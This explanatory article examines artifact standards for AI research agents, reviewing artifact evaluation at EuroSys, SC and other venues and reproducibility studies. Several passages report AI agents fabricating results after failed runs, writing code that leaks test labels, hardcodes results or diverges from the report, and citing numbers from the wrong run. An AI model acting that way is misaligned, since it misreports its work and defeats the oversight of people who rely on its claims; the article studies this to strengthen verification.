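# Requiring AI research agents to deliver executable evidence for their claims

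## What it means to require executable evidence

An AI research agent is a software system that plans and runs experiments or analyses and reports the findings with little human help. Its output usually looks like a scientific paper, with a method, a table of numbers and a conclusion. The code, data, configuration and instructions for running it all make up the paper's artifact. An artifact standard is a rule that a claim counts only if it comes with an artifact that other people can run to check it. Computer scientists have tried voluntary forms of this rule on one another's papers since 2008. Agents now write papers faster than people can check them, which has revived the question of what evidence should be required to accompany a paper.

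"Executable evidence" can mean several different things. Suppose an agent reports that method A beats the baseline by two points on dataset D. Method A is a new way of training an image classifier, the baseline is the best existing way, and the points are percentage points of accuracy on test images that neither method saw in training. The agent can provide more or less evidence for this claim, and each addition rules out some ways it could be wrong.

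### One claim at rising levels of evidence

A careful reader who has only the paper can catch contradictions, such as a table that gives 1.4 points where the abstract gives two. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how psychologists used a program called statcheck to recompute roughly 250,000 p-values from the test statistics printed beside them, and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. But such checks can't catch invented results that are consistent with each other. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) prints two tables of classifier scores, invites the reader to pick the real one, and then reveals that neither is real. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on open-ended machine-learning research, describes coding agents that fabricated results to cover up failed runs,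 even when their instructions forbade it.

A self-reported checklist offers little protection against made-up results. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to confirm that they disclosed training details, error bars and computing resources. The question about error bars might prompt an agent reporting a two-point lead in accuracy to add that accuracy varied by a point and a half from run to run, which would make the lead look much weaker. The checklist can therefore catch accidental omissions, but as Keita and Homan point out, an author who made the numbers up can tick "yes" on every line.

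Once the code is public, a reader can check it for method A. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 repositories that agents wrote while trying to improve published AI models. In 28 of them, the code did not match the report. Ten implemented something substantially different from the method described, seven let test data or labels leak into training or tuning, and one had its results typed into a script. One report attributed an improvement on a standard causal-inference test to propensity-feature augmentation, but the code that produced the score used a different technique. However, readers can find such mismatches only by reading the code, and the repository may be incomplete. The auditors started with 188 repositories and dropped 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

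Running a repository's code shows what is missing from it. In one of the audited repositories, the file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name. The auditors could run only the last stage of the experiment and got an image-quality score of 30.66, compared with 32.24 in the report. They recorded the case as blocked because a missing file doesn't prove that the reported score was false.

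If everything is there and the program for method A runs to the end, we know that the code can produce accuracy figures, but not whether it produced the figure in the paper. Keita and Homan note that an author could hand in working code while the paper reports numbers from a different, more favourable run. This kind of mismatch seems to be common with agents, and it need not involve any intent to deceive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An automatic check that only looked for the reported value somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend asking which run produced the number instead.

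The history of a run matters more when the experiment is hard to repeat. If a method trains in ten minutes, a checker can ignore the history and rerun it. If training took three weeks on a cluster, or if the results vary a lot between runs, only a record made at the time can settle what happened. This is the argument for signed run records, which an outside party makes during the computation.

If someone other than the agent reruns the experiment and also gets two points, it is no longer plausible that the agent invented the number or copied it from the wrong row, provided the script runs the experiment that the paper describes. Someone must still judge what counts as the same result. A rerun that gives 1.6 points supports "A beats the baseline" but undermines "by two points". secartifacts' *Evaluator guide*, written for volunteers who check artifacts at a computer-security conference, includes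 a sample review of such a case. The imaginary reviewer measures 4,400 operations per second for the new system and 3,500 for the baseline. The first figure is somewhat lower than the paper's, but the claim was only that the new system is at least as fast as the baseline, so the reviewer recommends approval.

A correct number can still come from an unsound experiment. Suppose method A has no effect, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point because of the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. If the agent runs A twenty times and compares the best run with a single run of the baseline, it will on average report a lead of about 1.9 points. A script that fixes the winning seed will reproduce that lead every time. Leaked test labels will also affect every rerun, because they are still in the data.

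In *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008*, Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues quote an author who objected to an early checking effort at SIGMOD, a database conference. The author wrote that their own experiment was fully deterministic, so "if it is wrong, running again my own program would not detect it." The organisers replied that they wanted to know whether the code gave similar results when someone else ran it, and had never meant to declare experiments right or wrong.

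In the audit by Shen and colleagues, 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match what the report described. A rule that required only a matching rerun would have accepted all eight. The sample comes from a single agent system and excludes every repository with missing pieces, so the proportion may not hold for other agents. The guide for security reviewers already tells them to read the code as well as run it, because similar output alone "is not enough".

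The strongest evidence comes from a second team that doesn't use the agent's code. It reads the paper, writes its own version of method A, prepares dataset D from scratch and measures the lead again. If the lead is still there, no bug or leak peculiar to the agent's program can explain it. The rebuild can't rule out errors that both teams share, such as mislabelled images in D or a baseline that neither team tuned. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret, because the method may not work or the paper may leave out a detail that the method needs. A successful rebuild supports the claim about method A but doesn't show that the agent ever ran the experiment, since an invented number can happen to be right.

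### Badges, and the difference between reproducing and replicating

Computer scientists have formal names for most of these levels. The ACM, their main professional body, defines five badges that papers carry to show which check their artifacts passed. The descriptions below follow *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), and the last column draws on *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022).

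| Badge | What it certifies | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive | Nobody has to evaluate the contents |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifact runs and performs as described | An evaluation committee |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | It is also documented well enough for others to adapt | An evaluation committee |
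| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results with the authors' artifact | Sometimes an evaluation committee; researchers dispute whether that suffices |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results with an artifact of their own | A separate study |

The last two rows are easy to mix up. Reproducing a result means that someone other than the authors obtains it again with the authors' own artifact, while replicating it means obtaining it again without that artifact, by building the experiment from scratch. Older papers use the words the other way round because the ACM once did. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that its publications board swapped the two definitions, on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in other sciences. Badges up to 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions (Version 1.0) and later ones follow the new definitions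 (Version 1.1). The ACM did not change existing badges, so a "Results Replicated" badge from early 2020 means what "Results Reproduced" means today.

Both definitions require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision". For method A, the agent would have to say in advance how far a rerun's result may be from two points before the rerun counts as a failure.

Conferences turn these definitions into working rules. CAIS's *Badges*, the rules of an ACM conference, requires one script per experiment for the reproduced badge, plus a script that turns the output into something close to the paper's tables. Such a script is a reproduction script, meaning a program that regenerates a reported table or number from the artifact without human or AI help. The checker should spend no more than a few minutes of active time, unless a problem needs real debugging. CAIS also wants the scripts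 documented so that a researcher can confirm they match the claims.

### Claims that code cannot settle

The claim about method A suits an artifact standard unusually well because the training, the test and the scoring are all computation, which another computer can repeat. For many research claims, only the final step happens on a computer.

A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned whether it had identified its products correctly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute to show how much such a laboratory's success depends on trustworthy measurement of its products. A reproduction script could regenerate the count of compounds from the stored measurements every time, but it could not verify which compounds the laboratory had made. Checking that requires a fresh sample,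 or at least an expert to reread the measurements.

The same limit applies to surveys. Code can recompute a percentage from a file of answers, but the answers may have come from the wrong people or been made up. When a result rests on judgment, as when experts score the quality of a set of papers, a script can recompute the average score but can't show whether the experts judged well. For claims like these, an artifact still guards against errors in the analysis, but the evidence for the rest has to come from the laboratory, the respondents or the judges. A standard that treated a successful rerun as proof of the whole claim would overstate what the rerun shows.

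### From database papers in 2008 to research agents

SIGMOD was the first database conference to offer to test its authors' programs. Its requirements, published in June 2007, aimed only to establish that the code exists, runs correctly on well-defined inputs and behaves compatibly with the paper. Submitting code was optional and did not affect acceptance. Of the 78 accepted papers, 44 achieved at least some repeatability, according to Manolescu and colleagues. The most frequent obstacle was that authors had put file paths, passwords and other settings for their own machines deep in the code, where others could not easily find them.

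The practice took its present form in 2011, when Andreas Zeller, programme chair of the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run a committee that would examine the material behind papers. This was the first artifact evaluation, a procedure in which reviewers obtain and run the artifacts of accepted papers. *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* (Krishnamurthi, 2012) explains that they chose the word "artifact" over "program" because they also wanted to cover models and data sets. To reassure nervous authors, the organisers started only after the conference had announced its decisions on papers, and they let authors keep a bad verdict private. The reviewers, nearly all doctoral students or recent graduates, judged whether an artifact met the expectations set by its paper, "no matter how low or incorrect those might be". The paper's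 ordinary reviewers judged whether the experiment was sound. Most conferences in software engineering and programming languages have since adopted some version of the procedure, though author participation and the hours required of reviewers vary.

That division of labour assumes enough competent people to read each paper closely, and their time is getting scarce. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 members. Verma notes that the surge in submissions coincides with better language models, but this doesn't show that the models caused it.

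*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment that isolates the effect of agents. The system wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, a little over 17 days, at about $1,120 each. The team then chose 88 volunteer reviewers, 55 of whom delivered at least one review. In a little over three weeks, the volunteers reviewed 140 papers, leaving 26 unreviewed, and 45 of the 140 had only one reviewer. The reviewers could consult the code, logs and raw output behind each paper, and they flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140. Reviewing most of the papers took 55 qualified people longer than the system took to write all of them. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds AI systems better at producing research output than at verifying it, so handing the checking to other AI systems may not solve the problem.

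In 2008, some researchers told the SIGMOD committee that they had lost their old code or kept no record of which documents they had sampled. Agents do have one advantage here, because they work in files from the start and keeping those files takes little effort. Tang and colleagues had their system publicly post its plans, code and logs as it worked, which is still unusual. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent released code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a particular run.

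## Artifact evaluation at EuroSys and SC: procedure, results and reviewers' hours

Artifact evaluation is the closest thing to an artifact standard that computer scientists have tried on whole conferences, so its records help show how much work such a standard would take. EuroSys, an annual conference on computer systems (operating systems, storage, networks and other software that applications depend on), has published its badge counts since 2021. SC, a large supercomputing conference, has asked its reviewers how many hours they spent.

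### How EuroSys evaluates an artifact

Suppose a team has built a new file system, the software that stores and finds files on a computer. The team claims in its paper that, on a cluster of 16 servers, the system writes data 30 percent faster than the best existing one and loses nothing when a server crashes. EuroSys invites the team to submit an artifact only after accepting the paper, and the paper will be published even if the team declines.

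*Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025), written by ten former chairs of the procedure, describes what happens if the team agrees. In 2025, authors had 13 days between acceptance and the artifact deadline. Authors choose which of three badges to apply for: Available, Functional or Results Reproduced. Along with the code and data, they submit an appendix that follows a template. The appendix lists the hardware and software the artifact needs, the main claims it supports and the experiment behind each claim, and explains how to compare a new result with the one in the paper. The file-system team might list the speed claim, name the script that tests it and warn that the script takes six hours to run.

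The chairs then assign reviewers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers who have volunteered. Each reviewer usually takes one to three artifacts, and each artifact gets three reviewers on average. The committee had 98 members in 2025 (a table in the same report gives 93).

Reviewing begins with a short phase called "kick the tires", which lasted a week in 2025. Before testing any claims, reviewers check that they can obtain the artifact, compile it and run a minimal example. If the team forgot a data file or a reviewer has no suitable machine, there is still time to ask for the file or find another reviewer.

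In the main phase, reviewers run the experiments listed in the appendix and vote yes or no on each badge. Under EuroSys' *Call for Artifacts*, they can question the authors throughout and remain anonymous. Authors see each review as soon as it is submitted and can repair the code or the instructions until the deadline. In 2022, according to that year's EuroSys chairs, 65 reviewers wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments on 33 artifacts, totaling about 120,000 words.

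Once the reviewers agree on the badges, the authors put the final version in a public archive. D'Elia and colleagues saw several teams accidentally delete key scripts or data while tidying up at this step, and only careful reviewers noticed.

Authors can fix problems as reviewers find them, so the procedure is more like assisted repair than an exam. Solal Pirelli, one of the 2022 chairs, reports in *Artifact evaluation, present and future*, an article for SIGOPS, the ACM's operating-systems group, that reviewers that year found bugs requiring small changes to some papers' results, but no claim turned out to be invalid.

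### Badges awarded from 2021 to 2025

Over five years, EuroSys awarded 161 Available badges, 136 Functional badges and 75 Results Reproduced badges. D’Elia and colleagues give these yearly counts:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 38 | 45 | 54 | 71 | 85 | 293 |
| Artifacts submitted | 22 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 45 | 165 |
| Available | 21 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 44 | 161 |
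| Functional | 18 | 27 | 24 | 25 | 42 | 136 |
| Results Reproduced | 14 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 21 | 75 |

In an average year, 58 percent of accepted papers took part. The 75 papers with the third badge make up about a quarter of all accepted papers. (The introduction to the same report puts that share at around half, which its own counts contradict.)

Of the 293 EuroSys papers, 128 had no artifact submitted, and another 90 took part without earning the third badge, in many cases because their authors never applied for it. Together these are three quarters of the papers, but their results did not necessarily fail to reproduce. When the 2022 chairs asked why 12 of that year's papers were missing, authors cited a lack of time, or hardware, code or data that they were not free to share. Participation and badge results are also affected by practical problems, which contributed to the drop in 2023, when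 some experiments ran too long, some needed hardware that reviewers lacked, and some authors had packaged their artifacts badly.

SC's counts are more helpful because they separate authors who failed from those who never tried. *Expanding the Scope of Artifact Evaluation at HPC Conferences* (Malik, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2022) reports that 50 papers accepted to the 2021 conference applied for the equivalent of the Results Reproduced badge, and 38 received it. For the equivalent of the Functional badge, 52 of 57 succeeded. So about a quarter of the authors who thought others could reproduce their results were wrong, or at least could not get the reproduction to work in the three to four weeks available, even with reviewers' help.

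More recent EuroSys results look better. For 2026, sysartifacts, a website where systems conferences post their results, lists 54 artifacts. All 54 earned the first two badges and 29 earned the third. Artifacts with the Available badge have also mostly stayed available. D'Elia and colleagues found in March 2025 that only two of the artifacts they checked had disappeared. One had been in a code repository that no longer exists, and the archive Zenodo had removed the other at its author's request.

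These results are probably better than a compulsory rule would achieve. Every team in the table volunteered after experts had read and accepted its paper. A standard for research agents would also cover papers whose authors would rather not take part, and papers that no expert has read. Machine learning, the field where agents have written most of their papers so far, also has little experience with artifact evaluation. As of 2025, its conferences had none, according to D'Elia and colleagues, although volunteers do rerun published work in a separate reproducibility challenge.

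### Authors choose which claims to test

The file-system team lists its speed claim in the appendix but omits its claim about crashes. Three reviewers run the speed test and measure a 28 percent lead, and the paper appears with a "Results Reproduced" badge on its first page. Many readers will assume that the badge also covers the crash claim, which the reviewers did not test.

D'Elia and colleagues say that reviewers usually award badges after running only some of a paper's experiments. The rules allow this, since the ACM's definition of the badge refers only to a paper's "main results", and at EuroSys the authors propose the list of those results. On several occasions, reviewers asked authors why a part that looked important was missing from the artifact. The chairs could calm these disputes but not settle them, because they didn't know the papers well enough to say which results mattered.

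The experts who reviewed the paper have a clear idea of what its artifact would have to show, but they don't write it down, and the paper and artifact committees hardly communicate. Pirelli traces this to conferences having "bolted on" artifact evaluation to an existing process. The paper's reviewers usually can't see the code when they decide whether to accept the paper, and the artifact's reviewers don't know what persuaded them.

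In 2022, EuroSys tried having the paper committee summarize the paper's main claims for the artifact reviewers, for some artifacts. According to the EuroSys chairs, the summaries helped reviewers decide which claims to reproduce, although reviewers sometimes struggled to match them with the authors' list. D'Elia and colleagues want to make this exchange routine, starting with a text box on the paper review form. Later, the paper reviewers would publish a list of what they expect the artifact to show, and the artifact reviewers would report on each item.

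In 2021, SC instead left it to the reviewers to decide with the authors which results were central. But the form that described each artifact had no place for the paper's main claims, so reviewers had to ask. Malik and colleagues list the question of which results to reproduce among the most common topics of correspondence.

A research agent can run all its scripts before it lists the claims to be checked, and then leave out every claim that a script fails to regenerate. A person might do the same, but an agent could do it for hundreds of papers with no colleague to object. An artifact standard for agents would therefore need someone else to draw up the list, for example by taking every numerical claim in the abstract, which requires a careful reader.

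Even with a good list, reviewers have to decide how closely their results must match the paper's. Half of the 88 reviewers at SOSP 2023, another systems conference, had never evaluated artifacts before. In SIGOPS's *Lessons Learned from Chairing the Artifact Evaluation at SOSP 2023*, the two chairs recall having to step in when some reviewers objected to minor differences in the numbers or criticised a paper's technique, which was outside their task. At EuroSys, most reviewers are new each year (only 11 people from the 2024 committee served again in 2025), so each committee has to learn these conventions again.

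### Some artifacts run only on the authors' machines

Testing the speed claim requires 16 servers, which few graduate students have available. Reviewers can borrow machines from Chameleon and CloudLab, two shared computing facilities for researchers, but Keahey and colleagues report that the wait for the most popular machines can be several weeks, which is longer than some conferences allow for the whole evaluation. Renting similar machines from a commercial provider for weeks would cost too much. If the servers also need an unusual network card, there may be nowhere to rent them.

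In such cases the authors often let reviewers log in remotely to the authors' machines. The SOSP chairs found that this worked well for many artifacts. But because the authors control the machines, a dishonest author could make one print saved results, and a remote reviewer would find that hard to notice. D'Elia and colleagues worry about the objectivity of such evaluations and call it "baffling" that some results can be reproduced only on the machines that first produced them.

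Remote access isn't always possible, since some universities forbid it. In one such case at SOSP, the chairs found three reviewers who had the right hardware, and the authors built a simulation for the others. A simulation can show that the software works, but the reviewer is no longer testing what the authors measured. Pirelli suggests that authors add a small experiment that fits on one machine. For the file system, this could be 16 simulated servers on a single computer with artificial network delays. A 30 percent lead in that experiment would be encouraging, but it wouldn't establish the lead on real servers.

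Research agents will probably face this problem with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. D'Elia and colleagues say competition for GPUs is already delaying evaluations, and they expect it to get worse.

### Reviewers' hours and authors' preparation

SC is one of the few conferences to have measured the work involved in artifact evaluation. In 2021 it had 48 artifact reviewers and received badge applications for 69 papers. Malik and colleagues surveyed the reviewers afterwards and received 14 replies. Respondents spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact, with answers ranging from zero to 30. Each reviewer had about 3.5 artifacts, or 40 to 50 hours of work in total. Half of the respondents ran into failures while evaluating, and 57 percent lacked adequate hardware. Most wanted no more than two artifacts next time.

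Fourteen people are a small sample, and they may differ from the 34 who didn't reply. The survey also doesn't separate the hours reviewers spent working from those they spent waiting for programs to finish. Still, the figure fits the organisers' plan of 20 hours per artifact, and they judged the workload reasonable. A speaker at the workshop that Keahey and colleagues describe estimated that one artifact can take longer to review than six papers.

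Reviewers have to fit these hours around their own research, often within two or three weeks. OSDI and ATC, two USENIX systems conferences, allowed 16 days for their shared evaluation in 2024. EuroSys allowed 60 days in 2021 but only about 20 in 2025, including the week of tire-kicking. Time is limited because the badges have to be ready before authors submit the final versions of their papers. In *Artifact Evaluation*, a talk for prospective reviewers, Stoica (2026) gives four weeks or a little more as typical for systems research. But for its 2027 networking conference, NSDI, USENIX set aside 67 days between the first artifact deadline and the decisions, and still finished a week before final papers were due.

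Artifact evaluation also takes authors' time. At OSDI and ATC in 2024, they had 12 days to package their artifacts after learning their papers had been accepted. Many don't start earlier, because the paper might be rejected and the work wasted. Packaging also demands more precision than writing, because a typo that a reader would skip over in a paper can stop the whole experiment if it's in a command. Keahey and colleagues cite a study of SC 2024 artifacts which found that most authors had never run their own, so they didn't realise what was missing.

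Research agents should be able to do this part with much less effort. EuroSys already advises authors to follow their own instructions on a fresh machine before submitting. An agent can do that overnight, fixing whatever breaks and repeating the test until it passes. A standard could reasonably require this test, and could also require that any artifact that fails on a clean machine be rejected before a person looks at it.

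### The risk of running unknown code

Artifact reviewers run programs written by strangers. The sysartifacts evaluator guide lists the reviewer's own machine as the first choice for running them. For artifacts that require a different operating system or several computers, it suggests Docker, a tool that packages a program with the software it needs. Docker partly isolates a program from the rest of the machine, but a malicious program may still escape, and bad configuration can expose the reviewer's files. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, isolates programs more strongly.

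An artifact can also become a security risk as it ages. The libraries it depends on may turn out to have vulnerabilities, and updating them could change the result. Keahey and colleagues recommend running such artifacts behind a gateway computer that controls all outside access.

At EuroSys, reviewers know who the authors are, and a researcher who planted harmful code would risk their career. When an agent wrote the code, it's possible that no person has read it. Reviewers of agent-written artifacts would therefore need disposable machines with no personal files or passwords and no open internet connection. This adds to the cost and rules out trying the code on a laptop.

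### An estimate for 1,000 agent-written papers

Checking agents' papers the same way would take roughly 39 hours per paper, assuming three reviewers per artifact, as at EuroSys, and 13 hours per reviewer, as at SC. For 1,000 papers, that is 39,000 hours, or 20 person-years if a person works about 1,950 hours a year.

The estimate assumes that:

- every paper comes with an artifact, and people do all the reviewing;
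- SC's average of 13 hours holds for agent-written papers;
- the three reviewers don't save each other any time;
- the work of chairs and authors, and the cost of computing, are left out.

SC made 133 review assignments for its 69 artifacts in 2021, or about two per artifact. At that rate, the total would fall to 26,000 hours. If every review took 30 hours, the longest time in the survey, three reviewers per paper would need 90,000 hours, or 46 person-years.

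Agent-written papers could be easier to evaluate than SC's. Tang and colleagues' system cost about $1,120 per paper, so its experiments can't have needed a supercomputer for long. But nearly all the SC reviewers surveyed exchanged messages with human authors, mostly about programs that wouldn't build and incomplete instructions. An agent can answer such questions only if its operator keeps it and its files available. Incomplete artifacts would also take up reviewers' time, and Shen and colleagues found many among agent-written repositories.

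Whatever the exact figure, reviewers would struggle to keep up. Tang and colleagues' system would take about 105 days to write 1,000 papers, which would need 3,000 reviews. If each volunteer did two, as most of SC's respondents preferred, that would require 1,500 volunteers, or about 15 times the EuroSys committee of 2025. Paying reviewers would also be expensive. At $30 an hour, the 39 hours for one paper would cost $1,170, slightly more than it cost to write the paper with the system.

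A stricter format, such as the one script per experiment that the CAIS conference requires, could save much of this time. At ten minutes per review, 3,000 reviews would take 500 hours. But ten minutes is only enough to start a script and compare its output with a table, not to read the code, and a rerun would not have caught some of the mismatches that Shen and colleagues found. Stoica proposes having an AI agent handle installation and setup as an intermediary between authors and human reviewers.

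### The dispute over whether the effort pays

In 2023, researchers at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems, debated whether artifact evaluation was worthwhile even for papers by people. *HotOS XIX Panel Report*, by the session's organisers De Viti, Pirelli and Anand (2023), summarises the audience's comments. Many felt that students did most of the work and learned little from it. Student authors sometimes spent months polishing an artifact, and student reviewers spent long hours testing it. Some reviewers were in their first or second year and lacked the experience to judge whether a result had been reproduced.

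The audience also questioned the purpose of rerunning experiments. One member pointed out that psychologists had turned to reproduction because of fraud in their field, and asked whether computer science had a similar problem. Most people thought there was too little evidence of fraud to justify checking every paper, and the report quotes the view that "there is no reason for the AECs [artifact evaluation committees] to be the police". They accepted that some authors might be sloppy, but thought a full rerun was too much work as a remedy. Most attendees wondered whether conferences should drop the Results Reproduced badge.

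They preferred that committees check whether an artifact is available and whether other researchers can use it. A reviewer of the file system would then spend little time checking whether the lead was 30 percent, and would ask whether a stranger could install the software, compare a new system against it and build on it. Anyone who needed the speed result could test it later.

*Artifact evaluation, theory and practice*, a follow-up opinion article by De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, builds on this to propose that conferences award a single badge for reusability, based on a detailed checklist. For instance, the code would have to match the design in the paper, and all input data would have to be included. Separately, conferences would publish short papers that confirm or contradict earlier results. To keep the standard high, the team would have to rerun the experiment with the original code and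 also rebuild it without that code. The original authors could respond.

The software engineering conference ICSE evaluates artifacts in a similar way. Under its 2026 *Call for Artifacts Submissions*, new papers can earn badges for availability and reusability, while only papers ICSE has already published can earn badges for reproduced and replicated results.

In *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)*, Baldassarre, Ernst and colleagues (2021) note that most artifacts receive the badges their authors asked for, and suggest that the reviewers' time might be better spent elsewhere. Of the software-engineering papers with badges that they found in the ACM's library, only about 5 percent were marked as reproduced and 2 percent as replicated.

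Neither observation is conclusive. Authors at EuroSys and SC fix their artifacts while reviewers are testing them, so a high pass rate may mean that the reviewing worked. A library that records badges misses researchers who reuse code without reporting it. Baldassarre and colleagues themselves found more than 1,600 cases of reuse in 170 recent papers, though they counted methods and statistical advice as well as software and data.

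Timperley, Herckis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 153 researchers for *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research*. They found that researchers valued artifacts, but that the people who made and reviewed them saw little benefit for themselves.

Several chairs have defended the effort. The SOSP chairs knew about the HotOS debate and found hardware harder to arrange than they had expected, but still called the task "profoundly meaningful". Pirelli gives a more concrete reason, which is that reviewers at EuroSys 2022 caught bugs that had affected published numbers. None of those bugs overturned a claim, though, which gives some support to those who doubt the effort is worthwhile. Keahey and colleagues describe artifact reviewers as exceptionally hard to find, but that doesn't seem to be true everywhere. EuroSys had so many volunteers in 2025 that each half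 of the committee served for only one of the year's two rounds.

D'Elia and colleagues, including Pirelli, take a position between the two camps. They want conferences to make some form of artifact evaluation compulsory, with exceptions for industry papers, because companies often can't release their code. Academic authors would first have to make their artifacts available and later show that they work. But the chairs consider reproduction too elusive to require of everyone.

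The HotOS argument against checking numbers depends on trusting the authors, which is harder to justify when the author is an agent. MLR-Bench found coding agents inventing results after failed runs, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found many numbers that came from the wrong experiment. Reusability may matter less. Even EuroSys artifacts from 2022 to 2024 had a median of only 6 to 14 Zenodo downloads, depending on the year, and researchers are unlikely to build on more than a few of 1,000 agent-written repositories. Leaving reproduction to whoever needs the result later would therefore leave most of the numbers unchecked.

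## Rerunning a decade of machine-learning papers in computer security

Artifact evaluation covers only authors who volunteer, and it happens within weeks of acceptance, while they still remember how their code works. For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Florida went back to ten years of machine-learning papers in computer security and tried to run the code, whether or not its authors had volunteered it for evaluation. They found code for 298 of 744 papers. They got 132 of those 298 artifacts to run, and 59 gave roughly the numbers in the paper.

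### How the team chose and tested the papers

The papers appeared between 2013 and 2022 at four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. In a typical one, researchers train a program to recognise malware and report how often it is right. To qualify, a paper had to discuss machine learning in one of its main sections and report a new performance figure for a model trained on data its authors had. Two people went through each year's papers separately, and the team kept every paper that either picked. The team chose machine learning partly because it needs less special equipment than, say, wireless security, so these papers should have been relatively easy to reproduce.

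A paper counted as having an artifact if the team could find the code for its experiments. They followed links in the paper, searched for its title and looked through the authors' websites. They found one artifact only through a Twitter thread. Code without data still counted, though the missing data often stopped it from working later.

The team then followed each artifact's instructions. If the code didn't run, they spent up to an hour on setup and debugging before recording a failure. A second person reviewed every verdict, and the team tried again if that person saw a way around the problem. They capped training at ten hours, although some papers called for months. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the figure in the paper.

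That margin is generous. Suppose method A, the image classifier from the first section, scored 94 percent and its baseline scored 92. A rerun that scored 90 percent would pass, even though it scored below the baseline.

### How many artifacts ran, and how many matched

| Conference | Papers | With code | Did not run | Ran, but incomplete | Ran, different result | Ran, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
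| CCS | 236 | 96 | 53 | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| IEEE S&P | 124 | 61 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 53 | 16 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 744 | 298 | 166 | 66 | 11 | 59 |

"Incomplete" means the program started but lacked settings, files or usable output. The last four columns add up to 302 instead of 298 because each conference's published counts add up to one more than its total. The paper gives the share of artifacts that ran as 44 percent in one place and 42 percent in another. Subtracting the 166 failures from 298 leaves 132, or 44 percent.

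Keita and Homan correctly cite the study as finding that 40 percent of papers had artifacts and 44 percent of those ran, so about 18 percent of all papers had working code. These figures don't measure whether the code reproduced the papers' results. It did for 59 papers, which is 20 percent of those with artifacts and 8 percent of all papers.

The work took an estimated eight person-years and well over 10,000 hours of computing. At 1,950 working hours a year, the labor averages about 21 hours for each of the 744 papers, most of which had no code to run.

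Rebuilding those experiments from the text would often be hard too. Of the 744 papers, 267 gave none of their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts, and another 165 gave only some. About 36 percent of the papers used data that the authors had collected themselves and not released, and nine in ten of those papers gave no reason for withholding it.

### Why the artifacts failed

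Olszewski and colleagues describe five common causes of failure but don't count how many artifacts each one affected.

The most common problem was with dependencies, the other software packages a program needs. Authors often didn't record which version of a package they used, and the current version no longer worked with their code. Some repositories from as late as 2022 needed TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library that the standard installer no longer provides.

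Many repositories also lacked files. Programs called functions in missing files or loaded trained models that were unavailable. Some authors supplied raw data without the labels, or without the script that prepared it for training. In one repository, the authors left the user to write the experiment.

Poor instructions were another obstacle. In 13 percent of the artifacts, the instruction file held at most a title, and another 30 percent lacked clear instructions or a list of dependencies. One artifact had more than 70 files, no guidance, and a main program whose code was disabled.

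Some undocumented choices affect the result without preventing the program from running. Only 22 percent of the artifacts fixed the split between training and testing examples, so rerunning the others could test the model on different examples. Only 17 percent included the trained model. Keahey and colleagues point out that authors in systems research often tune performance with environment variables, which are settings stored outside the program, and then forget to list them.

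Hardware was a problem mainly when the data was also missing. One well-documented artifact lacked its data, and collecting it again required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

Finally, many authors had never meant their code to reproduce the paper. They had published a demonstration or a tool, and 57 percent of the artifacts didn't output the results their papers claimed. One paper claimed a performance gain, but its code printed only "DONE!" and saved nothing.

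The same group later found similar problems beyond machine-learning papers. For *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), they collected 2,009 papers on all security topics from four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023. They found 579 artifacts and could run 35 percent of them. Only 78 papers, or 3.9 percent, had a working artifact designed to reproduce results. Another 56 papers had dead links to their code, and more than half of these were under four years old. One program looped endlessly, requesting a web page that no longer existed.

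The results improved over the decade. Of the papers published in 2013, 3 percent had code and fewer than 1 percent had code that still ran. For 2023, the figures were 50 and 21 percent. Some of the rise in working code may be due to age, because older code has had more time to break.

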